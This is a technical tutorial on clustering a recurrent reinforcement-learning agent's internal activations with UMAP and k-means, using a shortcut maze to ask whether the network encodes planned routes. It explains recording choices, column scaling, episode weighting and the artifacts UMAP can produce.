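# Clustering a recurrent network's internal states with UMAP and k-means to find routes and decisions

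## The question the method answers and the maze used as an example

Clustering internal states is a method for studying a neural network that controls an agent, a program that acts step by step in an environment. Between input and action, the network computes many intermediate numbers, the activations of its units. Any meaning these numbers have comes from training. To find out what information they carry, a researcher can record them while the agent moves around, group moments with similar activations, and check whether the groups match something recognisable, such as a place or a route. Routes are more interesting because if the activations differ between two routes while the agent is still on the part they share, the network may hold something like a plan.

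In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) used this procedure on agents in a simulated maze where a shortcut was sometimes available. They reduced the activity of one network layer to two dimensions with UMAP, which maps high-dimensional points into fewer dimensions while keeping near neighbours close. They then grouped the points with k-means, which divides points into k groups by assigning each point to the group with the nearest average. After further measurements, they concluded that the activity reflects the route an agent is heading for as well as its current location.

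### Agents, policies and recurrent layers

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent receives more reward. An episode is one run from a starting position to the goal or the time limit, and the sequence of positions in it is the trajectory. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward of 1 that arrives $n$ steps from now contributes $\gamma^{n-1}$ to the return, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so a shorter route to the same goal gives a higher return.

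One observation is often too little to act on. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had simulated a classic test in which a mouse swims to a hidden platform. Their agents received the colours and distances of walls within a field of view of one radian, so an agent sometimes had to turn before the poster that served as a landmark came into view at all. To cope with such partial information the network needs memory, and a recurrent layer supplies it. This is a layer whose activity at one time step feeds into its own activity at the next:

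$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the layer's activity at time $t$, and $f$ is the learned computation that produces it. Since $h_{t-1}$ depends on $o_{t-1}$ and $h_{t-2}$, the activity can retain information about observations from many steps back. Two moments with identical observations can therefore have different activity because the earlier observations were different.

The recurrent layer in both studies is a gated recurrent unit, a term that refers to the whole layer rather than to a single unit in it. For each unit, the layer computes a candidate value from the current input and the previous activity. The update gate, a number between 0 and 1, then sets how far the candidate replaces the unit's old value, from not at all to completely. A second number, the reset gate, controls how much of the previous activity enters the candidate. The layer computes both gates from the current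 input and the previous activity, using weights learned in training. A unit can therefore hold a value for many steps and drop it when a particular view appears.

### The shortcut maze

The arena is a square of 300 by 300 units. A long wall separates a corridor, 50 units high, from the space below it, and the goal lies at the corridor's end in the top-right corner, where the agent cannot see it. Every episode starts below the corridor, at a random position and heading. The agent can always take the long way round to the corridor's permanent entrance. A section of wall at the middle of the corridor is pink, and all the other walls are white. At the start of each episode, the simulation opens the pink section with probability $p$, which creates a shortcut. Each agent trains with one fixed value of $p$, from 0.1 to 0.8.

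The pink wall, the only coloured wall in the maze, disappears when the shortcut opens. The agent therefore loses its main landmark in exactly those episodes where the short route exists. The landmark's presence or absence could explain any difference in activity between the two routes.

The design imitates the dual-solutions paradigm, which tests how often people leave a familiar route to take a shortcut. Barhorst-Cates and colleagues had used it to compare people from Padua, where the streets are irregular, with people from Salt Lake City, where the streets form a grid and mountains are constant landmarks. In the simulation, $p$ represents the home town.

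The agent has 12 sight lines. Each returns the distance to the wall it meets and two numbers for the wall's colour, one for white and one for pink, which makes 36 inputs. The agent receives no coordinates and no compass heading. Its four actions are turning left by 0.2 radians, turning right by the same angle, moving forward 10 units, and staying put. Thirty forward moves cross the arena and about 31 turns make a full circle, so the limit of 200 steps per episode gives a competent agent plenty of time. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0.

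Every layer of the network has 64 units. The recurrent layer is the last one before the network splits into two branches. One branch produces the policy, and the other estimates the value, which is the return the agent can expect from its current state onward. The recurrent activity therefore serves both branches, which matters when interpreting it. An agent close to an open shortcut will collect its reward sooner than one that has to take the long way, so training the value estimate alone favors recurrent activity that separates the two situations.

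Liu and Borisyuk trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that collects a batch of experience under the current policy, makes the actions that turned out well more probable, and limits how much each update can change the policy. Training lasted 6 million time steps, counted from when an agent's mean episode length first fell below 180. An untrained agent moves at random and may take a long time to find the goal, especially if the shortcut is seldom open. Starting the count later keeps this early luck from affecting the comparison.

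To measure behaviour, they froze copies of each network at 36 points in training and ran every copy from the same 50 starting positions, once with the shortcut open and once with it closed. With the shortcut closed, agents at every value of $p$ soon became close to optimal. With it open, agents trained with $p = 0.1$ ended near 50% shortcut use, and agents with $p$ of 0.3 or more ended near 100%. Half is not a bad result for agents that had met an open shortcut in only one training episode out of ten, and the two researchers think that longer training might bring all the agents to the optimum. But the 50% is an average, so each of these agents may divide its episodes between the routes, or some may have learned the shortcut while others have not. The difference matters for a cluster analysis, which deals with one agent at a time.

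### Why the whole layer, and why time steps

The joint activation vector lists all 64 activations in the recurrent layer at one time step. It is a point in activation space, which has one dimension per unit. As the agent moves through the maze, the vector traces a path through this space.

Liu and Borisyuk first looked at the units one by one, using a heatmap for each. They laid a 30 by 30 grid of points over the maze and gave each point an average of the unit's activity, weighted towards the time steps when the agent was nearby. Some heatmaps are easy to read, with high activity in a corner or along the corridor, but others are mostly noise. A noisy unit may still contribute to a clear signal, because the layers that follow receive weighted sums over all 64 units. Suppose that unit A varies between −0.5 and 0.5 on both routes, and that unit B equals A on the long route and A plus 0.2 on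 the short one. Neither unit reliably identifies the route by itself, because its values on the two routes largely overlap, but the difference B − A is always 0 on the long route and 0.2 on the short one.

A single unit can sometimes be informative on its own. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained recurrent agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena, and found a unit that was active exactly when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. After 45,000 training games this information was still spread over many units, but by about 200,000 games one unit carried it. Whether one needs the whole layer can therefore depend on how long the network has trained.

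Liu and Borisyuk use k-means to cluster units as well as time steps, so the two analyses are easy to confuse. To cluster the units, they pooled the heatmaps of all units from all agents and all 36 checkpoints and divided them into 12 groups. The group averages form six pairs, in which one member is roughly the other with its sign reversed. Some groups respond to the corridor, some to its long-way entrance, and others to the goal corner. During training, the share of units in the group with the clearest response to the goal corner fell, and the share in the entrance group rose.

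The recording can be laid out as a table with a row for each time step and a column for each unit. Clustering heatmaps turns each column into a map and groups the maps, which shows the spatial patterns that units have in common. Clustering joint activation vectors instead groups the rows, so each cluster is a set of moments when the layer as a whole was in a similar state. Only the second method can separate two visits to the same spot. If a unit's activation there is high before the shortcut and low before the long way round, its heatmap shows an intermediate value, and the difference between the routes is lost before clustering starts.

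### The procedure and what a match could mean

The analyst runs a trained agent through a set of episodes and records the joint activation vector at every time step. UMAP reduces these vectors to points on a plane, and k-means divides the points into a chosen number of clusters, whether or not there are gaps between them. The analyst then compares the clusters with the agent's position at each time step and the route it took in that episode.

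Since k-means receives neither positions nor routes, a match between clusters and routes reflects structure in the activity itself. Liu and Borisyuk often found such matches in well-trained agents. Two explanations would produce much the same cluster plot. The network may hold a plan, meaning an internal state that precedes the agent's choice of route and helps to cause it. Or the states may differ for another reason that correlates with the route, such as whether the pink wall is in view, a slight difference in where the agent stands, where it came from, or how near the reward is.

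### Earlier uses

The method has had this difficulty from the start. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 short artificial sentences built from 29 words. Each word had an arbitrary code, so no two words resembled each other at the input. After training, he froze the weights and recorded the 150 hidden activations at each of more than 27,000 word occurrences. He then averaged the vectors for each of the 29 words and applied hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by joining the most similar items first. The tree separated verbs from nouns, and animate nouns from inanimate ones. In a footnote, Elman passed on Tony Plate's warning that averaging could produce such groups even in a network that had learned nothing, because hidden activity depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same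 category tend to follow similar words. The footnote's remedy was to cluster the individual vectors as well.

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, came closer to the question of routes. They trained a network to predict the next letter in strings from a small artificial grammar, which can be drawn as nodes joined by arrows labelled with letters. The hidden states clustered by node, and within each node by the path that had led there. In a reduced version of the task, the untrained network's states already grouped by letter and, within each letter, by the preceding sequence, though the distances were small. Early training almost erased this division, and further training built up path differences that helped prediction. Even then, some states remained divided by path where the path didn't affect the prediction. A recurrent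 layer separates histories to some extent by construction, so clusters that follow the route in a maze do not by themselves show that the agent has learned to plan, or that the separation affects what it does.

Later work mapped game-playing agents with t-SNE, an older method with much the same purpose as UMAP. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, mapped 120,000 game states from Atari agents using the 512 activations of the last hidden layer. They interpreted the maps by hand, using colours to show features such as the player's position. These networks had no recurrent memory and instead took a short run of recent frames as input. Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Visualizing Dynamics*, automated the interpretation. They grouped the mapped points into 20 clusters with a variant of k-means that also considers each point's neighbours in time, which ordinary k-means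 ignores. In Pacman, the clusters largely followed the agent's location on the screen. The paper presents this as evidence of an internal model of the game, but location is visible in the input, so a network that only responded to the image might well produce similar clusters.

Jaderberg and colleagues also made a t-SNE map, coloured by game situation. Separately, they tested 200 yes-or-no facts about the game by fitting a simple classifier to the agent's internal state for each one. More recent work pairs UMAP with a similar check. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), which studies agents that make soup with a partner, presents a UMAP picture of the hidden states alongside a linear probe, a one-layer classifier trained to predict the partner's working speed from those states. The probe uses the hidden states themselves, so its accuracy does not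 depend on how UMAP arranged the points.

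## Recording the activity of the recurrent layer

The recurrent layer usually starts each episode with all its values at zero. At each time step, after the layer has computed $h_t$ and before the agent moves, the analyst copies the layer's 64 numbers into a new row of the table.

Everything stored in a row with an activity vector should describe the same moment. If a program saves the agent's position after the move, it pairs each activity vector with a position whose view the network has not yet received. Occasionally, an event should be paired with activity from the next step, because the network has no information about the event until then. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to cross simulated houses using only a sense of their own movement. To test whether the agents' memory registered collisions, the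 researchers used the memory at step $t+1$ to predict whether the action at step $t$ had hit something, since only the next movement reading could reveal it. A linear classifier was right 98% of the time on held-out data.

### Choosing the layer

Liu and Borisyuk chose the recurrent layer because it acts as the agent's memory and because both branches use it, so it probably holds information useful to the policy and the value estimate. They note that other researchers have analysed the penultimate layer of the actor, the branch that produces the policy.

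The branches have no memory of their own and compute everything from $h_t$, so two moments with the same $h_t$ also have the same activity in every later layer. The later layers can lose information about the route that is present in $h_t$, but they cannot add any. They are quite likely to lose it on the stretch that the routes share. If moving forward is the best action there whichever route the agent will take, the actor can produce the right output without preserving that information.

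Evidence from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, fits this. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a recurrent network made up of channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. The channels that feed the output predicted the agent's next move almost perfectly, but not later moves. Other channels predicted moves more than ten steps ahead, so a recording of the output channels alone would not have captured the plan. The comparison with the maze network is loose, because these output channels are inside the recurrent layers. The choice among recurrent layers may matter less. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for information about future moves in each of the three recurrent layers of a similar Sokoban network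 and found little difference between the layers.

The shared layer is also used for the value estimate, so an actor layer is worth recording too. This takes little extra effort, and a route difference that appears in both layers is at least available to the policy.

### Hidden state and cell state

In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the layer used in the maze, the update is

$$h_t = (1-u_t)\odot h_{t-1} + u_t\odot \tilde h_t$$

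where $u_t$ is the update gate, $\tilde h_t$ is the candidate value, and $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit. The vector $h_t$, the hidden state, is both the layer's memory and its output, so there is only one vector to record. The other common recurrent layer, the LSTM (long short-term memory), keeps two:

$$c_t = F_t\odot c_{t-1} + I_t\odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = G_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

Here $F_t$, $I_t$ and $G_t$ are the forget, input and output gates. The next layer receives only the hidden state $h_t$. The cell state $c_t$ stays inside the layer, and *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) calls it an "unexposed memory vector". If a unit's cell state is 2 and its output gate is 0.05, its hidden state is about 0.05. A recording of hidden states would therefore show a nearly inactive unit, even though the unit holds a large value for later use.

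Studies differ in which state they record. Wijmans and colleagues joined the hidden state and cell state into one vector of 3,072 values. The two Sokoban studies worked on the same type of network, but Bush and colleagues read the cell state and Taufeeque and colleagues read the hidden state. Both found plans, so the choice of state doesn't always determine the result. For a question about memory, recording both states is safer.

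The cell state does bring a problem of scale. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) point out in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that an LSTM's cell state is unbounded, whereas a GRU's activity stays between −1 and 1 because each new value is a weighted average of the old one and a candidate within those limits. When they trained small LSTMs to recognise strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, the networks learned to use individual units as counters. If one unit in a maze agent rose by 1 at each step while the others stayed small, it would reach 50 in a 50-step episode, and distances between rows would mostly measure elapsed time.

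### Fixed starts and frozen copies

Liu and Borisyuk recorded activity during the same evaluation episodes they used to measure behaviour. Each agent had 3,600 episodes, from 50 starts, two states of the shortcut and 36 checkpoints. The checkpoints are closer together early in training, when performance changes fastest.

Using the same starts at every checkpoint makes the recordings comparable. With new random starts each time, one recording might contain more episodes that begin near the shortcut, which would raise the share of short routes and the number of rows from that part of the maze even if the network had not changed. Fixed starts also allow the open and closed runs from each start to be compared as a pair. After the start, the maze responds deterministically to the agent's actions, so if the agent always takes its most probable action, the two runs are identical until a sight line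 meets the section of wall that differs. An earlier difference in activity suggests a mistake in the recording or a state left over from the previous episode.

If the agent always takes the most probable action, as the trained agent did in *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019), the start and the state of the shortcut completely determine the route. This makes runs repeatable, but repeating a run gives no new data. If the agent instead samples its actions from the policy, several runs from the same start with the shortcut open may take different routes. Comparing those runs is more useful for the question about plans.

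The weights are frozen during recording because training changes the function $f$ that produces $h_t$. If learning continued, the same observations would give different activity at the beginning and end of the recording, and clusters might separate early episodes from late ones. For the same reason, each frozen copy of the network needs its own table. Rows from two separately trained agents are even harder to combine, since unit 12 in one network has no particular relation to unit 12 in the other.

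The initial value of the recurrent layer belongs in the record too. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied agents that attempt the same task over several episodes and keep their recurrent activity when the environment resets. The first row of an episode then depends on the previous episode, so a cluster could reflect the route taken there. Setting the layer to zero at the start of each episode removes this influence, but it also makes the first few rows similar across episodes.

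### What to log beside the activations

Jaunet and colleagues recorded an agent that collected items in a world built on the video game Doom. At every step they saved its view, action probabilities, memory vector, position, orientation and health, which took about 30 megabytes per episode. The maze agent's view is only 36 numbers, so a complete log takes little storage.

| Logged with each row | Check it makes possible |
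|---|---|
| Position | Does a cluster simply cover one region? Do the routes still differ at matched positions? |
| Heading | Do rows at the same spot differ because the agent faces another way? |
| Observation | Do the 36 inputs alone, above all the pink ones, already produce the same clusters? |
| Action probabilities | Do the clusters differ in the next move, or does the activity diverge before the policy does? |
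| Action taken | Do the clusters follow the last movement? |
| Value estimate | Could nearness to the reward explain the clusters? |
| Episode number | Does a cluster come from many runs or a few? |
| Step number | Do the clusters only separate early rows from late ones? |
| Shortcut open or closed | Do the routes differ among open episodes alone? |
| Route finally taken | Do the clusters match the route before the agent reaches the point where the routes part? |

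The analyst can also impose the saved actions on other agents as prescribed trajectories, and use them to check for a common false lead, clusters that reflect actions rather than routes. When Wijmans and colleagues mapped their agent's memory with t-SNE, they found four clusters: one for collisions, one for forward moves without a collision, and two for turns. They had first selected the ten units that best predicted collisions, so the map gives little information about the other 3,062. But *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which maps the hidden states of simple recurrent networks without such a selection, also reports separation by the previous action. Those networks receive the action as an input. The maze agent does not, but its hidden states could still cluster by action because each turn shifts its view. If the long way requires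 more right turns, the analyst could then mistake clusters of turns for clusters of routes.

The analyst can fill in the route only after the episode ends, and then copies it into all of the episode's rows. Bush and colleagues had to label future moves in the same way. An episode that reaches the time limit may have no route and needs a separate label.

### Scaling the columns

UMAP and k-means both work from distances between rows. The squared distance between the rows for steps $s$ and $t$ is

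$$\lVert h_s-h_t\rVert^2=\sum_{i=1}^{64}(h_{s,i}-h_{t,i})^2$$

Unit $i$ contributes, on average over random pairs of rows, twice its variance to this sum. Suppose four units have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other sixty have one of 0.05. Leaving out the factor of two, the four contribute $4\times0.25=1$ and the sixty contribute $60\times0.0025=0.15$, so 6% of the units supply 87% of the squared distance. If those four units follow position, the clusters will tend to follow it too, even if the other sixty carry a consistent signal about the route.

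Standardising each unit, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, gives all 64 the same weight. A unit that hardly varies then counts as much as any other, though its small fluctuations may be noise. UMAP's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends normalising by default, but advises against it for features with meaningful relationships to one another, such as latitude and longitude. Units in one GRU layer fall somewhere in between. They share a range, but the next layer multiplies each by a learned weight, so a small variation in one unit may affect the output more than a large variation in another, and neither raw nor standardised values measure a unit's influence. Liu and Borisyuk standardised their heatmaps, but they don't mention scaling when they describe the UMAP step. It seems sensible to run the analysis with and without standardising, and to distrust clusters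 that appear in only one of the two runs.

The mean and standard deviation should come from the whole table. If each episode were standardised separately, a unit that holds one value throughout the short route and another throughout the long one would lose that difference. A lasting plan might produce this pattern.

### Long and short episodes

A table with one row per step gives longer episodes more weight. If 50 episodes by the long way take 70 steps each and 50 through the shortcut take 30, the long way supplies 3,500 of the 5,000 rows. An episode in which the agent gets stuck until the 200-step limit adds 200 rows, perhaps nearly all from one corner. K-means places its cluster centers where the rows are concentrated, so it may divide the long way into several clusters and leave the shortcut with one.

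To make every episode count equally, the analyst can weight each row by 1 divided by the length of its episode, if the algorithm accepts weights. Otherwise, the analyst can draw the same number of rows from each episode. Drawing, say, 20 rows from each of 100 episodes leaves a table of 2,000. Spacing the draws at equal distances along the path also reduces the number of rows in which the agent is turning on the spot.

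A more drastic solution is to keep only one row per episode. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* averages the hidden states over the last 50 steps of each run for its UMAP picture. Averaging suits a question about a partner whose speed stays the same. In the maze, the last 50 steps could be the whole episode, so the average would have to cover only the steps before the routes split, and it would hide the moment when the activity begins to differ.

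### Five thousand rows, one hundred runs

With 100 episodes of about 50 steps, the table has about 5,000 rows and 64 columns. The rows are far from independent, because a recurrent layer is designed to carry information from one step to the next. This makes each unit's activity autocorrelated, meaning that it correlates with a delayed copy of itself. If a unit's update gate stays at 0.1, 90% of its old value remains after one step, 35% after ten, and 4% after thirty.

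The agent's slow movement also makes neighbouring rows resemble each other. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) tests a simulated drone with an LSTM. Its probes recovered the drone's position and its distance to the nearest intruder from ten steps earlier with decodability scores of 0.72 to 0.84, and from thirty steps earlier with scores of 0.55 to 0.64. The paper attributes this to memory, but a drone's present position also indicates roughly where it was ten steps ago. The cause doesn't matter for a cluster analysis, because UMAP will often link a row to the rows just before and after it either way.

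A cluster can therefore be just a stretch of time. An expert who tried the tool built by Jaunet and colleagues selected a t-SNE cluster that turned out to be consecutive steps, from the start of the episode until a green armor came into view. He interpreted it as the agent's first objective. He then found a unit that switched when the green armor appeared. In other episodes the unit also responded to a red armor, which he could not have learned from more rows of the first episode.

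If neighbouring rows have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further step, 50 rows determine a unit's average about as precisely as three independent rows. The route is the same in every row of a run, so each run gives only one observation of it, and 100 runs give 100 observations. In the 50 runs with the shortcut closed, the agent has no choice to make. If it takes the shortcut in half of the other 50, there are about 25 runs with each choice.

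Any later test should therefore assign each episode entirely to either the training set or the test set. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained decoders for a foraging agent's past and future positions on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest. The same split would be misleading for routes, since a decoder could match the activity to an episode in its training data and output that episode's route. Bush and colleagues avoided this problem by training on 3,000 episodes and testing on 1,000 different ones.

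All 100 runs also come from one network. More episodes make the description of that network more reliable, but they cannot show whether another agent with the same training would develop the same clusters. Taufeeque and colleagues studied one Sokoban network in detail, then checked their findings on four other independently trained networks. Liu and Borisyuk trained several agents and report that clusters "often" separated the two routes, but they illustrate these clusters with a single agent, trained with $p = 0.1$. Counting the agents that showed the separation would provide stronger evidence than a larger table from any one of them.

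## Reducing the activity to two dimensions with UMAP

UMAP assigns each row of the recording a point in two dimensions. It first builds a graph that links each row to the rows most similar to it, then moves the points until linked ones lie close together. Only the first step uses distances in activation space, so the plot is also missing anything the graph leaves out.

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, justify the graph with topology and category theory, but the computation requires neither. A few steps of the computation account for most of the ways the picture can mislead, so it helps to follow it step by step.

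### Building the graph

For each row $x_i$, the algorithm finds the $k$ nearest other rows and computes two numbers from their distances. The offset $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, ignoring exact copies of the row. The scale $\sigma_i$ sets how quickly the strength of a link fades with distance. The link from row $i$ to its neighbour $j$ then has the weight

$$w_{i\to j}=\exp\left(-\frac{\max\big(0,\;d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i\big)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

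and UMAP searches for the value of $\sigma_i$ at which the $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$. McInnes and colleagues chose this total by experiment.

For a row with three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, the offset is 1, so the weights are $1$, $e^{-1/\sigma}$ and $e^{-2/\sigma}$. They must add up to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$. If $z = e^{-1/\sigma}$, then $z+z^2=0.585$, so $z\approx 0.41$ and $\sigma\approx 1.13$. The weights are therefore 1, 0.41 and 0.17.

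If the neighbours are instead at distances 101, 102 and 103, subtracting the offset of 101 leaves 0, 1 and 2 as before, so the weights are again 1, 0.41 and 0.17. The graph is the same, even though in the first case the third neighbour was three times as far away as the first, and in the second it is only 2% farther. Changing the scale doesn't affect the weights either, because at distances 10, 20 and 30, $\sigma$ also grows tenfold.

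Distances of 100 cannot occur in the maze recording, because each of the 64 activations stays between −1 and 1, so no two rows can be more than 16 apart. But neighbours at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 also get the same weights as neighbours at 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. A row recorded while the agent turns on the spot, which has many near-copies, therefore has the same kind of links as a row from a rare situation unlike any other. So neither the density of points in a UMAP picture nor the width of the gaps between them can be taken as a property of the data.

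The weights so far have a direction, since row $j$ may be among the nearest neighbours of row $i$ without the reverse being true. UMAP merges the two directions with

$$w_{ij}=w_{i\to j}+w_{j\to i}-w_{i\to j}\,w_{j\to i}$$

If we treat the weights as probabilities, the combined weight is the chance that at least one of the two links exists. Weights of 0.41 and 0.17 combine to 0.51. Weights of 1 in one direction and 0 in the other combine to 1, so an isolated row keeps its full link to the crowd even if no row in the crowd has it as a neighbour.

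### Laying out the points

On the page, two points at distance $D$ have the similarity

$$q_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+a\,D^{2b}}$$

UMAP chooses $a$ and $b$ to approximate a curve that equals 1 up to a minimum distance and falls off exponentially beyond it. With the default settings, $a$ is about 1.58 and $b$ is about 0.89 (Islam and Fleischer, 2025, *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*). Two points then have a similarity of 0.97 at a distance of 0.1, 0.39 at a distance of 1, and 0.08 at a distance of 3.

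The stated aim of the layout is to minimise

$$-\sum_{i<j}\Big[w_{ij}\log q_{ij}+(1-w_{ij})\log(1-q_{ij})\Big]$$

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. With 5,000 rows there are about 12.5 million pairs, nearly all of them unlinked, so UMAP samples pairs instead of computing the full sum. In each round it picks links with a probability equal to their weight and pulls the two ends of each together. For each link picked, it also draws five points at random and pushes one end of the link away from them. The step size shrinks to zero over 500 rounds for a small table, or 200 for a large one.

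The step size has to shrink because the pull can overshoot. Islam and Fleischer calculate that at the full step size, two linked points less than 1.07 apart jump past each other and end up farther apart than they started. In their test on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, neighbouring images ended 1.71 apart on average with a constant step size, compared with 0.56 when the step size shrank as usual.

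UMAP also needs a starting position for each point. By default, it computes these positions from the graph, using the eigenvectors of a matrix that records which rows are linked. This spectral start places well-connected parts of the graph near each other, and it may affect the broad arrangement of the finished picture more than the pulling and pushing does. In *On UMAP's true loss function*, Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) cite work by Kobak and Linderman, who attributed UMAP's reputation for preserving large-scale structure to its starting positions and found that t-SNE also captures more of that structure when it starts in a similar way.

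### Settings and defaults

Most analysts use the Python package umap-learn, McInnes and colleagues' own implementation. Its defaults, listed in the *UMAP API Guide*, apply to any analysis that doesn't state other values.

| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `n_neighbors` | 15 | Number of neighbours per row in the graph |
| `min_dist` | 0.1 | How tightly points can pack on the page |
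| `metric` | Euclidean | How UMAP measures the distance between two rows |
| `random_state` | none | The seed, which makes the random choices repeatable |
| `n_components` | 2 | Number of dimensions in the embedding |
| `init` | spectral | Starting positions of the points |

The number of neighbours matters most because it determines what enters the graph. Larger values preserve more of the overall shape but average away fine detail. Small values can also make chance variation look like structure. When McInnes and colleagues drew points uniformly at random from a cube, low settings produced structure even though the data contained no groups. This effect weakens as the sample grows.

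The UMAP paper describes `min_dist` as "essentially aesthetic", which is fair if people only look at the plot. It matters more if an algorithm later groups the points by their distances in the plot, because a low value packs clusters tightly and makes the gaps between them look cleaner.

Euclidean distance is a reasonable choice for activations. The main alternative, cosine distance, compares only the direction of two vectors, so it would treat a pattern of activity and the same pattern at half the strength as identical. If a network used the strength of a pattern to signal how near the goal is, cosine distance would discard that information.

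UMAP gives a somewhat different picture on each run unless the random seed is fixed. To measure how much the pictures vary, McInnes and colleagues shifted, rotated and rescaled one embedding to fit another as closely as possible, then measured the remaining distances. On a dataset of one million cells, a UMAP embedding of only 5% of the cells was closer to the full embedding than t-SNE's was at any sample size. This is encouraging, but that sample was still ten times the size of the maze recording. Fixing the seed makes a picture repeatable but not more accurate. Running several seeds is more informative, as long as the analyst doesn't keep only the best-looking run.

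### When episodes turn into strands

The rows of a recording come in sequence, so a row's nearest neighbours are often the rows just before and after it. With the default settings, these can be the only neighbours UMAP uses for that row.

umap-learn counts each row as its own first neighbour, so the default of 15 leaves 14 places. Suppose that the activity moves by 0.1 per step in a roughly straight line, and that the closest states from other episodes are 0.8 away. The seven steps before a row and the seven after it all lie within 0.7 and fill every place. In the middle of the episode, then, no row has a neighbour from any other run, and nothing on the page pulls this stretch towards the others. The episode becomes a strand of its own. Near its start and end, where there are rows on only one side, some links to other episodes may survive, and the strand may hang from the rest of the picture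 by its tips.

This is a serious problem for studying routes because each episode has only one. Colouring the points by route therefore gives each strand a single colour, and the picture looks well sorted even if the layer holds no information about the route. A simple check is to recolour the picture by something irrelevant that is also constant within an episode, such as whether the episode's number is odd or even. If the odd and even episodes look just as well sorted, the picture shows episodes and gives little evidence about routes.

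The easiest remedy is to raise `n_neighbors`. Once it exceeds the number of rows in the longest episode, every row must have at least one neighbour from another episode. For episodes of up to 50 steps, a value of 51 is enough. An episode that reaches the 200-step limit would need a value over 200, well above the 2 to 100 that umap-learn recommends, so it is better to shorten such episodes or leave them out.

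The number of neighbours can also be too high. If 25 runs take the shortcut and each has four rows on a particular part of the shared approach, only 100 rows there belong to shortcut runs. With more than 100 neighbours, UMAP has to link some of these rows to runs on the other route or to other parts of the maze, and a small but real difference between the routes may disappear.

Thinning the rows in time has a similar effect. If the analyst keeps every fifth row, a row's neighbours from its own episode are five times as far away, so its nearest neighbours can include states from other episodes. This is roughly equivalent to multiplying `n_neighbors` by five. Thinning 5,000 rows this way leaves 1,000, which is still acceptable. McInnes and colleagues advise care with fewer than 500, because the approximations that make UMAP fast work less well on small tables.

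A more direct remedy is to exclude neighbours that are close in time. umap-learn accepts a precomputed list of neighbours, so the analyst can require each row's neighbours to come from other episodes, or to be at least ten steps away if they come from the same one. Closeness in time alone then can't create a strand. But consecutive moments may land far apart in the plot, and a state that occurs in only one episode gets a full-strength link to its nearest allowed neighbour, however different the two are.

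This explanation of strands, including the three remedies, is inferred from how UMAP builds its graph, not from an experiment on recurrent networks. The odd-even check takes almost no work, so it is worth using to test the inference on the recording at hand.

### Tears and exaggerated clusters

False structure can also arise without sequences. umap-learn's *Using UMAP for Clustering* warns that UMAP does not fully preserve density and can create "false tears in clusters", which divide the data too finely. The guide calls clustering UMAP output somewhat controversial. For analysts who do it anyway, it recommends using more neighbours (30 in its example), setting `min_dist` to 0, and trying more than two dimensions.

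The easiest way to see how a tear forms is to follow a single point. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025) drew 500 points from two overlapping groups and embedded them with t-SNE. They then added one point and moved it in small steps from the center of one group to the center of the other, keeping all the other points fixed in the embedding. Although the added point moved steadily through the data, its position in the embedding jumped from one cluster to the other between 47% and 48% of the way across. Around the midpoint, there were two good positions for it in the embedding, far apart, and a tiny change in the data determined which one it took. Points that lay between the groups ended up inside one cluster or the other, which hid the overlap.

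The same study found a second kind of break. When t-SNE considers too few neighbours, the map has many small areas where points can settle, and they collect there in fragments that have no counterpart in the data. Larger neighbourhoods reduced the fragments but didn't always prevent the larger tears. Even with a large neighbourhood, t-SNE split a smooth rolled-up sheet of 1,000 points in two. The detailed demonstrations use t-SNE, but the framework also covers UMAP, and the study reports similar patterns in other methods in the same family.

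UMAP can split a gradual change in activity into separate clusters, and in a maze this break could easily be mistaken for a decision. For example, the layer's activity may drift gradually from one state to another as the agent approaches the shortcut, while the UMAP plot could show the episode staying in one cluster for several steps and then jumping to another. To check whether the jump reflects a real switch, the analyst can plot the distance between consecutive rows in the original 64 dimensions, which peaks at a real switch but not during a gradual drift.

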